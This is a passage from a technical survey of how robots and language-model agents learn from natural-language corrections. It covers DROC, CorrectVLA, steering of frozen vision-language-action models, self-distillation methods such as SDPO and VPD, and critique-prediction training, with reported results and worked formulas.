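Zha and colleagues tested skill-level corrections on five kinds of task, including putting tape in a drawer and hanging a cup on a rack. In most of them, the robot did the task three times, with the objects moved or replaced between rounds, and a person corrected it until it succeeded. In the first round, DROC needed fewer than half as many corrections as Code as Policies, an earlier system that treats every correction as a new instruction and saves nothing. After two rounds, DROC needed few or none. Neither system had any saved lessons in the first round, so DROC's early advantage comes from how it interprets corrections. The later decline in corrections comes from the lessons it saved.

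In the tests of plan-level corrections, the robot learned from one task and then attempted a related one. The baseline was a version of DROC that saved old plans without extracting lessons from them.

| What the lesson was about | Corrections on the new task, DROC | Corrections, saved plans only |
|---|---|---|
| The user's preferences | 0.5 | 1 |
| What the robot can do | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Common sense | 0 | 1.5 |
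| The surroundings | 0.5 | 1.5 |

These averages come from seven pairs of tasks with three trials each. The researchers chose the pairs so that the lesson from the first task applied to the second. For example, a robot first learned to put scissors in the white drawer because the user wanted stationery there, and was then asked to clear the table. The tests therefore show that DROC can find and use a relevant lesson, but not how often it would use an irrelevant one. Three of the researchers gave all the skill-level corrections, and they knew better than most people which corrections the system could use.

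### What remains after the correction

| | LILAC | YAY Robot | DROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate effect | Changes what the joystick does | Replaces the robot's current command | Changes the plan or the code for one step |
| What the system keeps | Nothing | New weights in the high-level policy | Written rules and saved values |
| When the robot can use it | – | After the next retraining | After the current plan or step |
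| Where it applies | – | When the cameras show something similar | In tasks with similar descriptions and objects |

YAY Robot can learn things that are hard to write down, such as what a bag looks like just before an object gets caught in it. However, it needs many examples, and training builds mistaken corrections into its weights along with good ones. DROC can reuse a single correction minutes later, and a person can read the lesson it stored and delete it if it is wrong.

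Written lessons can go out of date. One lesson in the plan-level tests was that the white shelf was full, which stops being true as soon as somebody removes a book. DROC updates its notes on objects after each skill the robot performs, so it could easily miss a change that a person made.

Newer systems have mostly followed DROC in keeping lessons as text or code. Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, had six people correct a robot that was standing a cup upright on a table, then asked it to stand a box upright on a shelf. Without the lessons from the first task, the robot failed for all six people. With the lessons and no further corrections, it succeeded for four. When people could correct it again, corrections per trial fell from 4.67 to 0.83. Some of that drop may be because people had learned which corrections worked, but such practice can't explain the four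 successes without corrections.

In this system, called ARCHITECT, people comment after a failure or at the end of an attempt. Chen and colleagues also tested whether a vision-language model could take the person's place. Across eight tasks, the robot succeeded in 81% of attempts after corrections from an expert and 38% after corrections from the model. The expert could see problems that were hard to detect in the images, such as the gripper releasing an object too far above the surface because of a depth camera error. People also know things about objects that an image doesn't show, for example that a baseball will slip if the gripper closes too fast.

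In Chen and colleagues' trials, the robot's memory was built from corrections. When a grasp happened to work, no one commented, so the robot had no lesson to use when a similar grasp failed later. Of the three people who made only one correction on the first task, two saw the robot fail on the second. In *From Local Corrections to Generalized Skills*, Christie, Dai and colleagues (2026) present MEMO, a system that also saves the code from successful steps. MEMO groups this code with corrections from many users, removes repeated and contradictory advice, and turns the result into general templates, such as a function for opening doors of different sizes. They argue that DROC can only adjust the skills it started with, while a robot with these templates can write new ones.

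## Robot trials on large pretrained policies

YAY Robot had to retrain part of its policy to retain a correction. Retraining a vision-language-action model (VLA) for every new table or kitchen requires new demonstrations, so several groups have kept the policy's weights frozen and looked for other ways to use a sentence of feedback. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, first asked which failures a sentence could repair.

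### Four kinds of failure

Kwon and colleagues tested two VLAs, π0.5 (a successor to π0) and OpenVLA-OFT (Kim and colleagues' faster version of OpenVLA). Both had been trained on the same 40 tasks from LIBERO, a simulated robot-arm benchmark, and the tests used 90 other LIBERO tasks with 74 different instructions. OpenVLA-OFT failed at least once on 73 of the instructions and π0.5 on 60, and one person labelled all 133 cases.

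| Failure | What the robot does | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Misreads a phrase such as "the middle bowl" | 47% | 50% |
| Perception failure | Takes the wrong object, such as a can instead of the milk | 25% | 22% |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right target but misjudges how far or how hard to move | 23% | 22% |
| Multi-step planning | Finishes the first part of the task and abandons the second | 5% | 7% |

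The errors in the largest group mostly involve point of view. For example, when the policy was asked for the middle bowl in a row, it took the bowl in the middle of the camera image.

Kwon and colleagues wanted the smallest correction that could work, so they used sentences only to change the size of a movement. This can help with execution misalignment, where the robot has the right target and plan but its gripper stops a few centimetres too high. It can't help with the other three kinds of misalignment, because a push to the left doesn't specify which bowl is the target. Once the push ends, the policy chooses its target again from the same instruction and nearly the same image.

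The shares probably depend on how the test was set up. These robots worked in familiar scenes with new instructions, which tends to produce misunderstandings. Changing the scene could produce a different mix. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) reports that modest changes to the camera position or the robot's starting position cut success from 95% to below 30%. When Kwon and colleagues moved a real robot's base, every failure in picking up a familiar object was a missed grasp. The close agreement between the two VLAs is also weaker evidence because the same person labelled both.

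### From a sentence to a push

In their system, CorrectVLA, a person watches a video of one failure and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". The language model GPT-5 mini turns it into four items:

(z, −1, more, [1.0, 2.0])

These are the dimension (z is vertical), the sign (down), the size and the time window in seconds. There are seven possible dimensions: three for position, three for rotation and one for the gripper. The size is one of three words, each covering a range of the largest step that the robot's controller allows: "slightly" is 0.3 to 0.5 of that step, "more" is 0.5 to 0.8, and "much" is 0.8 to 1.0. GPT-5 mini picks a number within the range. The system then adds a bias δ to the policy's own action:

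corrected action = a_t + δ_t, where δ_t = w φ(t)

Here w is the signed size of the bias, and φ(t) rises from 0 at the start of the window to 1 and falls back to 0 at the end. Suppose w is −0.6 and φ peaks halfway. The bias is −0.3 at 1.25 seconds, −0.6 at 1.5 and −0.3 at 1.75. If the policy outputs a vertical command of 0.1 at 1.5 seconds, which would raise the arm slightly, the arm receives −0.5 and goes down. After 2 seconds the bias is zero, and the policy's commands reach the arm unchanged, starting from a lower position.

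A correction only has to move the arm to a position from which the policy can complete the task. In one simulated task, π0.5 got stuck at the top drawer with a black bowl until time ran out at 13.3 seconds. With half a second of extra downward movement at the start, it finished the task.

The system uses one sentence of feedback for a whole task, replaying the same bias on later attempts. This works only if the policy makes a similar mistake at a similar time. The system rescued 9 of 10 failures in the black bowl task and did worst on closing the top drawer, where the policy failed differently each time.

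### Rescues and breakages

On the 40 training tasks, retrying with a correction turned 65 of 139 failures into successes, raising the success rate from 93.1% to 96.3%. On the 90 new tasks, it did so for 33 of 328 failures, raising the success rate from 27.1% to 34.4%. Those 33 successes came from corrections for only four instructions, and they make up about half of the failures caused by misjudged movement.

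These figures include some luck. Each retry began from the same starting position but with fresh randomness in the policy, so some would have succeeded without a correction, and Kwon and colleagues did not run plain retries for comparison. The simulation also applied a correction only after the policy had failed. A real robot usually has to act before anyone knows how the attempt will end, so what matters is the effect over all attempts:

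gain = p ρ − (1 − p) β

p is the policy's failure rate, ρ the share of failures that the correction rescues, and β the share of successes that it ruins. Kwon and colleagues measured all three for one task, putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. The policy alone failed in 9 of 50 episodes. With the correction replayed in every episode, 5 of those 9 succeeded, but 8 of the 41 earlier successes failed. The gain is 0.18 × 0.56 − 0.82 × 0.20, or about −0.06, so success fell from 82% to 76%. At the same rates of rescue and breakage, the correction would start to pay only if the policy failed more than about 26% of the time. (Luck works in both directions here, since a few of the 41 might have failed on a second run anyway.)

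The trials on a real arm avoid this problem because the correction ran on every trial. π0.5 had picked and placed objects 95% of the time in the workspace where it was fine-tuned, before the researchers moved the robot's base.

| Task after the move | Without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Pick and place, familiar object (each of two conditions) | 10/30 | 30/30 |
| Pick and place, new object | 2/30 | 24/30 |
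| Folding a shirt | 0/30 | 0/30 |
| Stacking boxes | 0/30 | 0/30 |

The jump to 30 is too large to be luck. Each set of 30 consisted of three runs of ten, and with familiar objects nearly all the uncorrected successes came from the one run in which the object lay where the policy usually found it. In the other runs it succeeded at most twice in ten, so a correction could hardly make the results worse. Each failing run needed its own sentence, which took 40 to 80 seconds to write, and moving the robot again would require new sentences. Because moving the base shifts everything by a fixed amount, a constant offset with no sentence or time window might have worked as well. Kwon and colleagues note that they did not make that comparison.

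The robot failed the two longer tasks in the way the labels predict. It completed at most one step, and pushing the arm further in some direction doesn't make the robot perform the next one.

### Can a model write the correction?

Kwon and colleagues gave GPT-5 mini the same failure videos and asked it for the same four items, with up to ten attempts to refine its answer. Its answers fixed none of the simulated failures. They conclude that the feedback's value comes from a person's sense of how large the miss was and when it happened.

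If plain retries often succeeded, harmless corrections from the model would have rescued at least a few, so the zero means that either luck played a small part in the 65 and 33 or the model's corrections did harm. The zero is weaker evidence about people and models in general, because GPT-5 mini is a small model, the prompting was simple, and the human corrections came from the researchers, who had set the three size ranges and knew roughly what "more" would do to the arm. An ordinary user might also have trouble judging that, and there was no user study.

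*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (2026), in which GPT-6 Astra controlled simulated robots directly, has been cited as evidence that a stronger model wouldn't close the gap by itself. GPT-6 Astra came first of 43 systems, with an average success rate of 22.5%, but on tasks that require precision its rate was only 4.0%, against 16.8% for the specialised policy in second place. These results fit the argument, but controlling an arm throughout a task is much harder than estimating one miss from a video. Nobody seems to have run the obvious test, which would use a current model, a careful prompt and corrections written by people outside the project.

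Models do much better when the missing information is what to do next. In *CoachSI*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 500 simulated kitchen states in which two robot policies had stalled, with no progress for 320 steps. When given the original instruction again, the policies completed the next part of the task only about 3% of the time. An instruction that correctly named the next step, such as "Turn on the front right burner of the stove", made them 4.6 times as likely to complete it. Instructions from a vision-language model working from the camera images produced 91% of that gain. Rewording the original instruction made no clear difference.

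Even so, a 4.6-fold increase from 3% reaches only about 13%. Most stalls persisted after the robot was told the right step, even though Tao and colleagues write that the policies can perform the next step but fail to identify it.

Having the model coach the policy throughout an episode lowered success from 47.4% to 41.9%. Coaching turned 28.7% of the policy's failures into successes, which added about 15 percentage points, so it must also have turned enough successes into failures to subtract about 21. The microwave result was similar, on a smaller scale. Tao and colleagues avoided this loss by training one of the policies on only the successful coached episodes, with the coach's sentences replaced by the original instruction. That policy then succeeded 56.8% of the time without a coach, compared with 51.9% after training on the same amount of its own successes. The figure was 59.3% when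 the coach had worked from a text description of the scene instead of images.

People can coach in this way too. The robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a VLA on unusually detailed instructions. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes how a person coached it through tasks absent from its robot data, such as loading a sweet potato into an air fryer. The coach gave one step at a time, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and then "open the air fryer", for up to five minutes. A high-level policy trained on the coach's sentences later replaced the coach and did roughly as well, without new recordings of anyone operating the arm. Language can therefore correct planning failures if the policy follows instructions closely and somebody supplies a sentence for each step.

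### Correcting what the robot has written

Language can also correct a robot's choice of target. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They trained OpenVLA to write down its reasoning before each action: a restatement of the task, a plan, the current step, a direction such as "move left", the gripper's position, and the name and location of every object in view. When the robot reached for a hammer after being asked for a screwdriver, the text showed that it had labelled the hammer as a screwdriver.

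A person could interrupt once per attempt with a remark like "no, the screwdriver is in the back right corner". ChatGPT rewrote the policy's written reasoning to agree with the remark, and the robot acted on the corrected text for the next five steps. On the hardest tasks, the policy succeeded 32% of the time without help, and Zawalski and colleagues report that one interruption increased this by 48%. They usually give such gains in percentage points, which would put the success rate at about 80%. Two VLAs that write no reasoning benefited less when ChatGPT worked the same remarks into their instructions.

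The correction works here because the model was trained to base its actions on the text. The model can still write one plan and carry out another, though Zawalski and colleagues found that the two usually matched. The method was slow because the model had to generate about 350 tokens per action, compared with 7 for OpenVLA. To speed it up, the researchers reused parts of the reasoning for several steps.

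### The same request in other words

All these methods assume that a policy that can do something will do it when asked. Watts and Cui (2026), in *Rephrase Before You Act*, found that this depends heavily on the wording. In one simulated task, π0.5 turned on a stove every time for "switch on the stove" and 2% of the time for "switch on the hot plate". In another, "fire up the stove" always worked and "turn on the stove" worked 6% of the time. Changing "Pepsi" to "pepsi" raised π0's success rate by 44 percentage points, even though the version they tested had already been trained on reworded instructions to make it less sensitive to wording. They compared hundreds of pairs without correcting for the number of comparisons, so the smaller differences could be due to chance, but a gap between 2% and 100% could not.

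Convoluted phrasing cut π0.5's success from 97% to 47% on tasks it had trained on. On tasks it had not trained on, success was near 50% however the instruction was phrased. Watts and Cui suggest that the policy uses language only where it learned to in training, which would reconcile these results with the evidence that VLAs ignore their instructions.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff (2026) altered instructions and traced the effects inside π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. Abstract rewording had little influence, while directional words had a great deal. This is mildly encouraging for corrections, which are often about direction, though a model that reacts strongly to "left" doesn't necessarily move the robot left.

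Watts and Cui searched for the best wording of each task to find out how much success depends on phrasing alone. π0 did 21 points worse on tasks with unfamiliar nouns than on tasks with familiar ones, but the best wordings reduced the gap to 3 points. A person who watches a robot fail may therefore conclude that it lacks a skill when it only needed an instruction with more familiar wording.

They then used a language model to derive 10 to 20 rules, such as keeping "plate" and never changing it to "dish", from thousands of scored phrasings. Before each attempt, another model rewrites the user's request according to the rules. They tested this on 363 requests from people who had watched videos of the tasks but never seen the official instructions. Success rose from 23% to about 28% on tasks that weren't used to derive the rules. Rewriting the requests without the rules produced nearly half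 of that rise. The gain is small compared with the swings that single words can cause, partly because some effects don't generalise. For example, adding "purple" to "eggplant" raised success by 61 points in one task and lowered it by 30 in another. All the tests were in simulation.

### Learning what to say, and when to say nothing

A fixed list of rules can't respond to what happens during a task. Jeong, Swamy and Bajcsy (2026), in *Learning What to Say to Your VLA*, trained a second model that looks at the camera images and gives the frozen VLA a new sentence every time it plans its next movements. No person comments on the robot. The steering model learns from what the VLA does with each sentence:

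1. A vision-language model watches videos of the robot and describes each stage, for example "pick up the green cube". The steering model learns to write such descriptions from the images.
2. GPT-5.4 rewrites the whole series of sentences in 16 ways. The robot tries them all, and the steering model trains on the series that raised success the most.
3. A small additional network looks at the first image and the instruction, and predicts how much steering will help. If the prediction falls below a threshold, the VLA receives only the original instruction.

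The trials in step 2 were essential. After step 1 alone, the sentences described the task sensibly but lowered success from 89.8% to 81.2% in simulated scenes with unfamiliar objects. The VLA may not respond well to wording that sounds right to a person or another model.

The obvious threshold in step 3 is zero, so that the model steers whenever it expects any benefit. In new situations that prediction is often wrong. Jeong and colleagues therefore used conformal prediction, a way of setting a threshold from past errors. They gathered cases in which steering had done harm and sorted them by predicted benefit. With m harmful cases and a tolerated error rate α, the threshold is the prediction at position

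k = ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α)⌉

counting from the lowest, where the brackets mean rounding up. With 19 harmful cases and α = 0.1, k is 18. If a new harmful case comes from the same distribution, its prediction is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it has at most a 10% chance of landing above the 18th. The guarantee lapses if the new situation differs from the ones used to set the threshold.

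On a real arm, with 30 trials per figure, success rates were:

| Task | VLA alone | Steering, threshold at zero | Steering, calibrated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort two cubes into baskets | 56.7% | 93.3% | 90.0% |
| The same, reworded | 6.7% | 60.0% | 63.3% |
| Put a bowl on a microwave and close the door | 73.3% | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| The same, reworded | 66.7% | 46.7% | 70.0% |

In the reworded microwave task, steering did harm until the calibrated threshold kept the model from steering. Among cases where steering would do harm, the threshold reduced the share in which the model steered from 61% to 2% across all real-robot tests and from 39% to 9% in simulation. Overall success in simulation rose only from 75.0% to 76.0%.

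On two tasks outside its training, steering also raised success from about 30% to between 73% and 80%. In another test, a person took a cube back out of its basket partway through. The VLA alone put it in the wrong basket, while the steering model issued a new sentence and the robot recovered.

Jeong and colleagues report that steering needed a fifth as much data as retraining the VLA, but this counts only the successful attempts used for training. Under their settings, the search in step 2 takes 320 attempts per task on the real arm, whereas CorrectVLA starts from a single failure. No wording can give the VLA a skill it lacks. In 7 of 13 simulated tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, neither steering nor retraining succeeded even once.

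### Learning the reason for a takeover

CorrectVLA stores how far to push and when, so its corrections stop working when the scene changes. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) tried to store the reason for the correction. A person takes control of the arm just before it fails, fixes the problem, hands control back and describes what mattered, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". The sentence identifies which aspect of the movement mattered, and the takeover shows when it mattered and what a better movement looks like.

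From these, a vision-language model writes a small program that scores the robot's behaviour:

cost = gate × ( correction + λ × task )

The gate is 1 when the correction applies, such as while the mug is near the plate, and 0 otherwise. The correction term measures the problem, here the mug's tilt. The task term keeps the robot making progress, and λ sets its weight. The program calculates all this from the 3D positions of the relevant objects, so it still works after somebody moves them.

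The system then tests the program against the person's actions. The program's score for the problem must be higher just before the takeover than during the person's correction, and it must cross a trigger level before every takeover. If either check fails, the model revises the program. The system sets the trigger at the lowest score it recorded just before any takeover while the gate was open, so somebody who steps in early makes the robot more cautious from then on.

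When a later attempt crosses the trigger, the frozen VLA generates several movements. The system predicts how each would move the objects and picks the one with the lowest cost. If two movements are otherwise equal but one would tilt the mug by 20 degrees and the other by 5, it picks the second.

On three real tasks, with 3 to 6 corrections each, the robot completed 61.0% of the stages on average, compared with 35.1% for the next-best method. In a simulated coffee-mug task, it reached 84% success after eight corrections, while retraining the VLA on at least as many takeovers reached 28%. The retrained policy improved only from the exact starting positions in which people had corrected it. After one correction about hitting a steam handle, the system also prevented the collision in all ten new scenes where the researchers steered the arm towards the handle.

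The simulated results benefit from a prediction step that used the simulator's own physics, making it as accurate as possible. The real robot relied on a simpler model of how objects move when gripped. Bahety and colleagues did not test the system on takeovers without the spoken or written reason, so the reason's contribution is unknown. Because the programs measure positions, they cannot directly represent a complaint about force, such as "don't squeeze it so hard".

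## Training language-model agents on written feedback

A language-model agent can take written feedback directly because its input is already text, whereas a robot policy needs some way to turn "a little to the left" into a movement. The agent's state is the text so far, including the task, any messages from users or tools, and its own output. Its action is the next token (a word or piece of a word) or, on a larger scale, a whole message or a click on a web page. Feedback is added to the same input as more text. It is harder to make the improvement last once that text is gone.

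### Keeping the feedback in the prompt

Reflexion, a method from 2023, stores written comments on failed attempts and puts them in the prompt for later attempts. The model's weights stay fixed, as they do when GPL receives corrections on a new task. Tayal and colleagues report that Reflexion solved 91% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of programming exercises.

Stored comments, like DROC's written lessons, can go out of date. Tayal and colleagues add that an error in a note affects every later attempt and that an attacker can plant false notes. As the collection grows, the system also needs a way to find the relevant notes.

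Ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations with feedback doesn't ensure that a model keeps its improvement when the feedback is removed. The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples several attempts at the same task and scores each by its reward minus the group's average. Song and colleagues used GRPO to train a model that received a critique after its first attempt and then tried again. The model learned to use critiques, and its second attempts improved, but its first attempts were no better than those of a model trained without critiques. On Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, it solved 35% of problems on the first attempt, compared with 37% for the other model.

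### One step of distillation

Distillation takes advantage of the fact that a model behaves differently when a critique is in its prompt. The model with the critique acts as the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. In the method of Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, called SDPO, the student attempts a task x, writes an answer y and receives feedback f. The teacher then goes through that same answer and computes, at each token, how probable every possible token would have been with f in view. Training minimises

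L = Σ_t KL( π(· | x, y_<t) ‖ π(· | x, f, y_<t) )

where y_<t is the part of the answer before token t. The KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q. It equals Σ_a p(a) log( p(a)/q(a) ), which is zero when the two are identical. Each update treats the teacher's probabilities as fixed, since the model could otherwise reduce the loss by learning to ignore the feedback.

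Suppose a language model plays Frogger and must choose between "up", "stay" and "left". It goes up, a car hits it, and the feedback is "a car was coming from the left". The KL divergence between its probabilities without and with this sentence is 0.34. For each action, a gradient step of size 1 changes the number that goes into the softmax by p ( log(q/p) + KL ):

| Action | Without feedback (p) | With feedback (q) | log(q/p) | Change | New p |
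|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.92 | −0.29 | 0.38 |
| Stay | 0.30 | 0.70 | +0.85 | +0.36 | 0.43 |
| Left | 0.20 | 0.10 | −0.69 | −0.07 | 0.19 |

Without any feedback in its prompt, the model now stays 43% of the time instead of 30%, and the divergence has fallen to 0.15. The feedback sentence didn't name an action, so the preference for "stay" came from the model's ability to infer what a car from the left implies.

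The log ratio in the fourth column serves as an advantage that differs from token to token, whereas GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the agent makes four attempts and dies in all of them, each reward equals the average and GRPO provides no learning signal, but distillation can still use the feedback on each death. Like DAgger, SDPO provides targets for situations the learner itself reached, but the targets come from the model instead of an expert.

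### What the programming results show

Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on 131 recent programming problems from LiveCodeBench, using the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. A program ran the model's code and returned feedback such as "division by zero", with the line number and the input that caused the error. SDPO raised accuracy from 27.9% to 48.8%, compared with 41.2% for GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy after a quarter as many attempts.

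If another attempt at the same problem had succeeded, the teacher's prompt also included that solution. In shorter training runs, accuracy was 39.9% with error messages alone, 42.6% with solutions alone, and 48.3% with both. The written feedback therefore improves accuracy, but the full gain depends on the model sometimes solving the problem by itself.

SDPO's lead over GRPO is also uncertain. Li, Nijkamp and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with the same model and problems in *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation*. SDPO scored 47.3% and GRPO 45.6%, which reduced the lead from 7.6 points to 1.7. This suggests that much of the lead depends on how well each team tuned its algorithms.

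Hübotter and colleagues compared storing feedback in the weights with keeping it in the prompt. They chose problems that the original model had less than a 3% chance of solving within 64 attempts. One version of the model updated its weights after each failure, while another kept a growing conversation of attempts and error messages. The version that updated its weights needed a third as many attempts to reach the same chance of finding a solution.

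### Learning from the second attempt

Song and colleagues use distillation differently. Their model reads the critique and writes a new answer, y₁, and training then makes that answer more likely as a response to the original task, x₀. The gradient is

E[ ( R(y₁) − b ) ∇ log π(y₁ | x₀) ]

where R is the reward and b is the average reward of the first attempts. The choice of b matters. Suppose a quarter of first attempts succeed but every second attempt does, because the critiques are so good. If b were the average of the second attempts, as is common, each would score 1 − 1 = 0, and the model would learn nothing from an excellent teacher. With the first-attempt average, each scores 0.75.

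Strictly, the formula should also correct for y₁ having come from a model with the critique in its context. The correction multiplies together one ratio per token. If each of 100 tokens is 5% less likely without the critique, the answer's weight falls to 0.006, while a few other answers can get very large weights. Song and colleagues found that training was more stable and worked better without the correction, even though omitting it biases the result.

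The learner was Llama-3.1-8B, and a model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques. After training, the learner solved 80% of Knights and Knaves puzzles on the first attempt, compared with 37% for GRPO. On a shortest-path puzzle, the figures were 83% and 39%. Gains in mathematics were much smaller, such as from 52.6% to 54.8% on one test. Results were worse when the researchers replaced each critique with a sentence that said only whether the answer was correct, so the content of the critiques mattered. But the critiques may have helped partly by passing on the larger model's own ability to solve the puzzles. The main comparison did not include a learner trained on the larger model's solutions, so it does not show whether critiques pass on that ability better than solutions do.

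### Training the teacher as well

In SDPO, the model's existing ability to interpret feedback limits how good the teacher can be. Li and colleagues argue that the teacher's guidance stops being useful once the student has learned the easy corrections. Their method, variational policy distillation (VPD), alternates between improving the teacher and training the student to imitate it.

To improve the teacher, VPD scores each of the student's attempts by how much more likely it becomes with the feedback C in view:

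r = β log( q(y | x, C) / π(y | x) )

Here q is the teacher, π is the student, and β is a constant. Training raises r for attempts that succeeded and lowers it for those that failed. If the feedback on a failed program raises the probability the teacher assigns to that program, the teacher has misinterpreted the feedback, and this step corrects the error. The student then learns from the teacher as in SDPO, with five student updates for each teacher update. The teacher and student share the same weights and differ only in their prompts.

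VPD scored 49.6% on the LiveCodeBench problems, 2.3 points above SDPO, or about three problems out of 131. The evidence from science questions is stronger. With Qwen3-8B, VPD averaged 77.2% across four subjects, compared with 74.4% for SDPO and 73.1% for GRPO. The "feedback" in those runs was a correct answer from another attempt. When the feedback was instead the model's critiques of its own failed attempts, VPD scored 78.1% and SDPO 74.9%. VPD's extra step made training 30% to 55% slower than SDPO.

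### Learning to predict the critique

A model can also learn to write the critique itself. Song and colleagues add a second loss to ordinary reinforcement learning:

L = −log π( c | x, y )

The model receives the task x and its own attempt y, and training raises the probability of the critique c that the teacher wrote. This doesn't directly teach the model to do the task better. Yet a model trained this way solved 88% of Knights and Knaves puzzles on the first attempt and 91% of the shortest-path puzzles, more than a model trained with distillation. Distillation did better on creative writing.

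Song and colleagues argue that success is too rare at first for the model to learn much from it. The untrained model solved about one in 17 Knights and Knaves puzzles, and only those successes earned a positive reward, whereas every failure came with a paragraph of feedback for the model to predict. In their account, predicting the feedback forces the network to represent what distinguishes a good attempt from a bad one, which then helps it act. A trained model can also critique and revise its own answers, though its accuracy stopped improving after a few rounds.

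All of these tasks end with a single answer. *Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested critique prediction on agents that take many steps. In τ²-Bench, an agent handles airline and shop requests by talking to a simulated customer and changing database records, and must follow the company's written rules. In WebShop, it searches a simulated online store and buys a product that meets a request.

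In Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), the agent attempts each training task 16 times, and a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, reviews every step. If the agent changes a booking without checking whether the fare allows it, for example, the training example keeps that mistake in the text and adds a fixed message saying that the step was wrong. The agent then learns to write the reviewer's critique, followed by the corrected action. It also learns to repeat its correct steps, with a tenth of the weight.

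The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, with no reviewer and no request for a critique. The "corrected action" agents learned the right step without seeing the mistake.

| Task and agent | Untrained | Corrected action | Critique only | Critique and action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 42.6 | 46.6 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 53.2 | 52.1 |
| τ²-Bench, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
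| τ²-Bench, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 59.3 | 60.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 60.3 | 65.3 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 59.5 | 62.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 60.4 | 61.0 |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 54.8 | 58.9 |

Adding critiques helped in all eight cases, by 8.4 points on average. The average falls to 5.6 without Nemotron on WebShop, which gained 27 points. The τ²-Bench figures come from 60 test tasks, so a lead of two or three points could be due to chance, but the consistent gains across all eight cases are harder to attribute to chance.

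Surprisingly, agents that learned only to write critiques beat those that learned only corrected actions. A critique such as "you should have checked the fare rules first" implies the right action and also includes the reason for it. That reason applies to other customers and bookings, whereas the corrected action fits only that conversation.

Learning from the agent's own mistakes also avoided a failure of plain imitation on WebShop. Agents trained to copy the larger model's complete attempts fell below their starting scores, to between 15% and 19%. They had learned to keep searching but not when to stop and buy. On τ²-Bench, though, copying worked slightly better than CAFT for two of the three smaller agents, and a mixture of the methods worked best for those two.

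### Practising with a teacher

Distillation and critique prediction are both meant to make feedback unnecessary. In two projects, Google DeepMind instead trained models to make better use of feedback. Both projects apply GPL's idea to conversations rather than grid worlds.

In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026) turned mathematics problems into conversations between a student and a teacher, using a method they call RL²F. The teacher can be a copy of the student model, but its prompt contains the solution, and it must guide the student without revealing the answer. A check found that it revealed the answer in about 0.3% of cases. The student receives a reward of 1 if it reaches the right answer within a set number of turns, and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning then makes the student more likely to respond to the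 teacher in the ways that led to success.

After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly matched the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro on hard mathematics problems with a teacher. Its average score on three other kinds of task, also with a teacher, rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Two-thirds of that gain came from a set of language puzzles. Training on the same kind of mathematics problems without conversation left the average unchanged.

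The test most relevant to sequential decision-making used ten multi-turn tasks without a teacher. On seven of them, the model trained in conversation did better than both the original model and the one trained without conversation. Its success rate in navigating mazes rose from 75% to 87.5%, but its poker result improved by only 2 points and it got worse at one code-editing task. The training may have carried over because using a teacher's hint and navigating a maze both require a model to change its plan in response to new text.

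Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, trained Gemma-3-12B in a similar way, with a reward that was multiplied by 0.7 after each turn, so a solution on the fourth turn was worth 0.34. Although training conversations lasted at most four turns, the model kept improving for up to ten turns in tests. Training on mathematics made it better at using feedback on code, and vice versa. A stronger teacher gave more useful comments during testing, but training with one made little difference.

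Cook and colleagues also tested problems whose details arrive one at a time, as they often do from real users. On mathematics problems of this kind, the trained model scored 69.9%, compared with 62.7% for the original model and 63.7% for a model trained without conversation. Models tended to guess before they had enough information, so the researchers first trained the model on conversations in which they had replaced some of its wrong answers with useful questions. The resulting model was more than five times as likely to ask for clarification.

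These models retain the skill of using comments, but lose the content of any particular comment when the conversation ends. Klissarov and colleagues describe turning that content into lasting knowledge as an unsolved problem. They partly addressed it by training the student to also predict the teacher's comments, without access to the solution, after which it could correct itself with no teacher. In their tests, this worked better than receiving comments from a teacher that knew the answer.

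### What users write next

Nearly all the feedback in these studies was written by models or produced by running code. People also often give chatbots feedback without being asked, by complaining, rephrasing a request or reporting that the code crashed. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* reduced such reactions to a simpler signal. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues, 2026) kept the words by using the user's next message as the feedback f in SDPO.

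In one example, a user asks for a yes-or-no answer, gets a full sentence, and objects. When the model is shown the objection, it assigns a lower probability to the words after "yes", so training makes them less likely. When the next message is an unrelated question, such as a multiplication problem after a request for an email, the probabilities hardly change and the model learns almost nothing from it, so no one has to separate feedback from other messages first.

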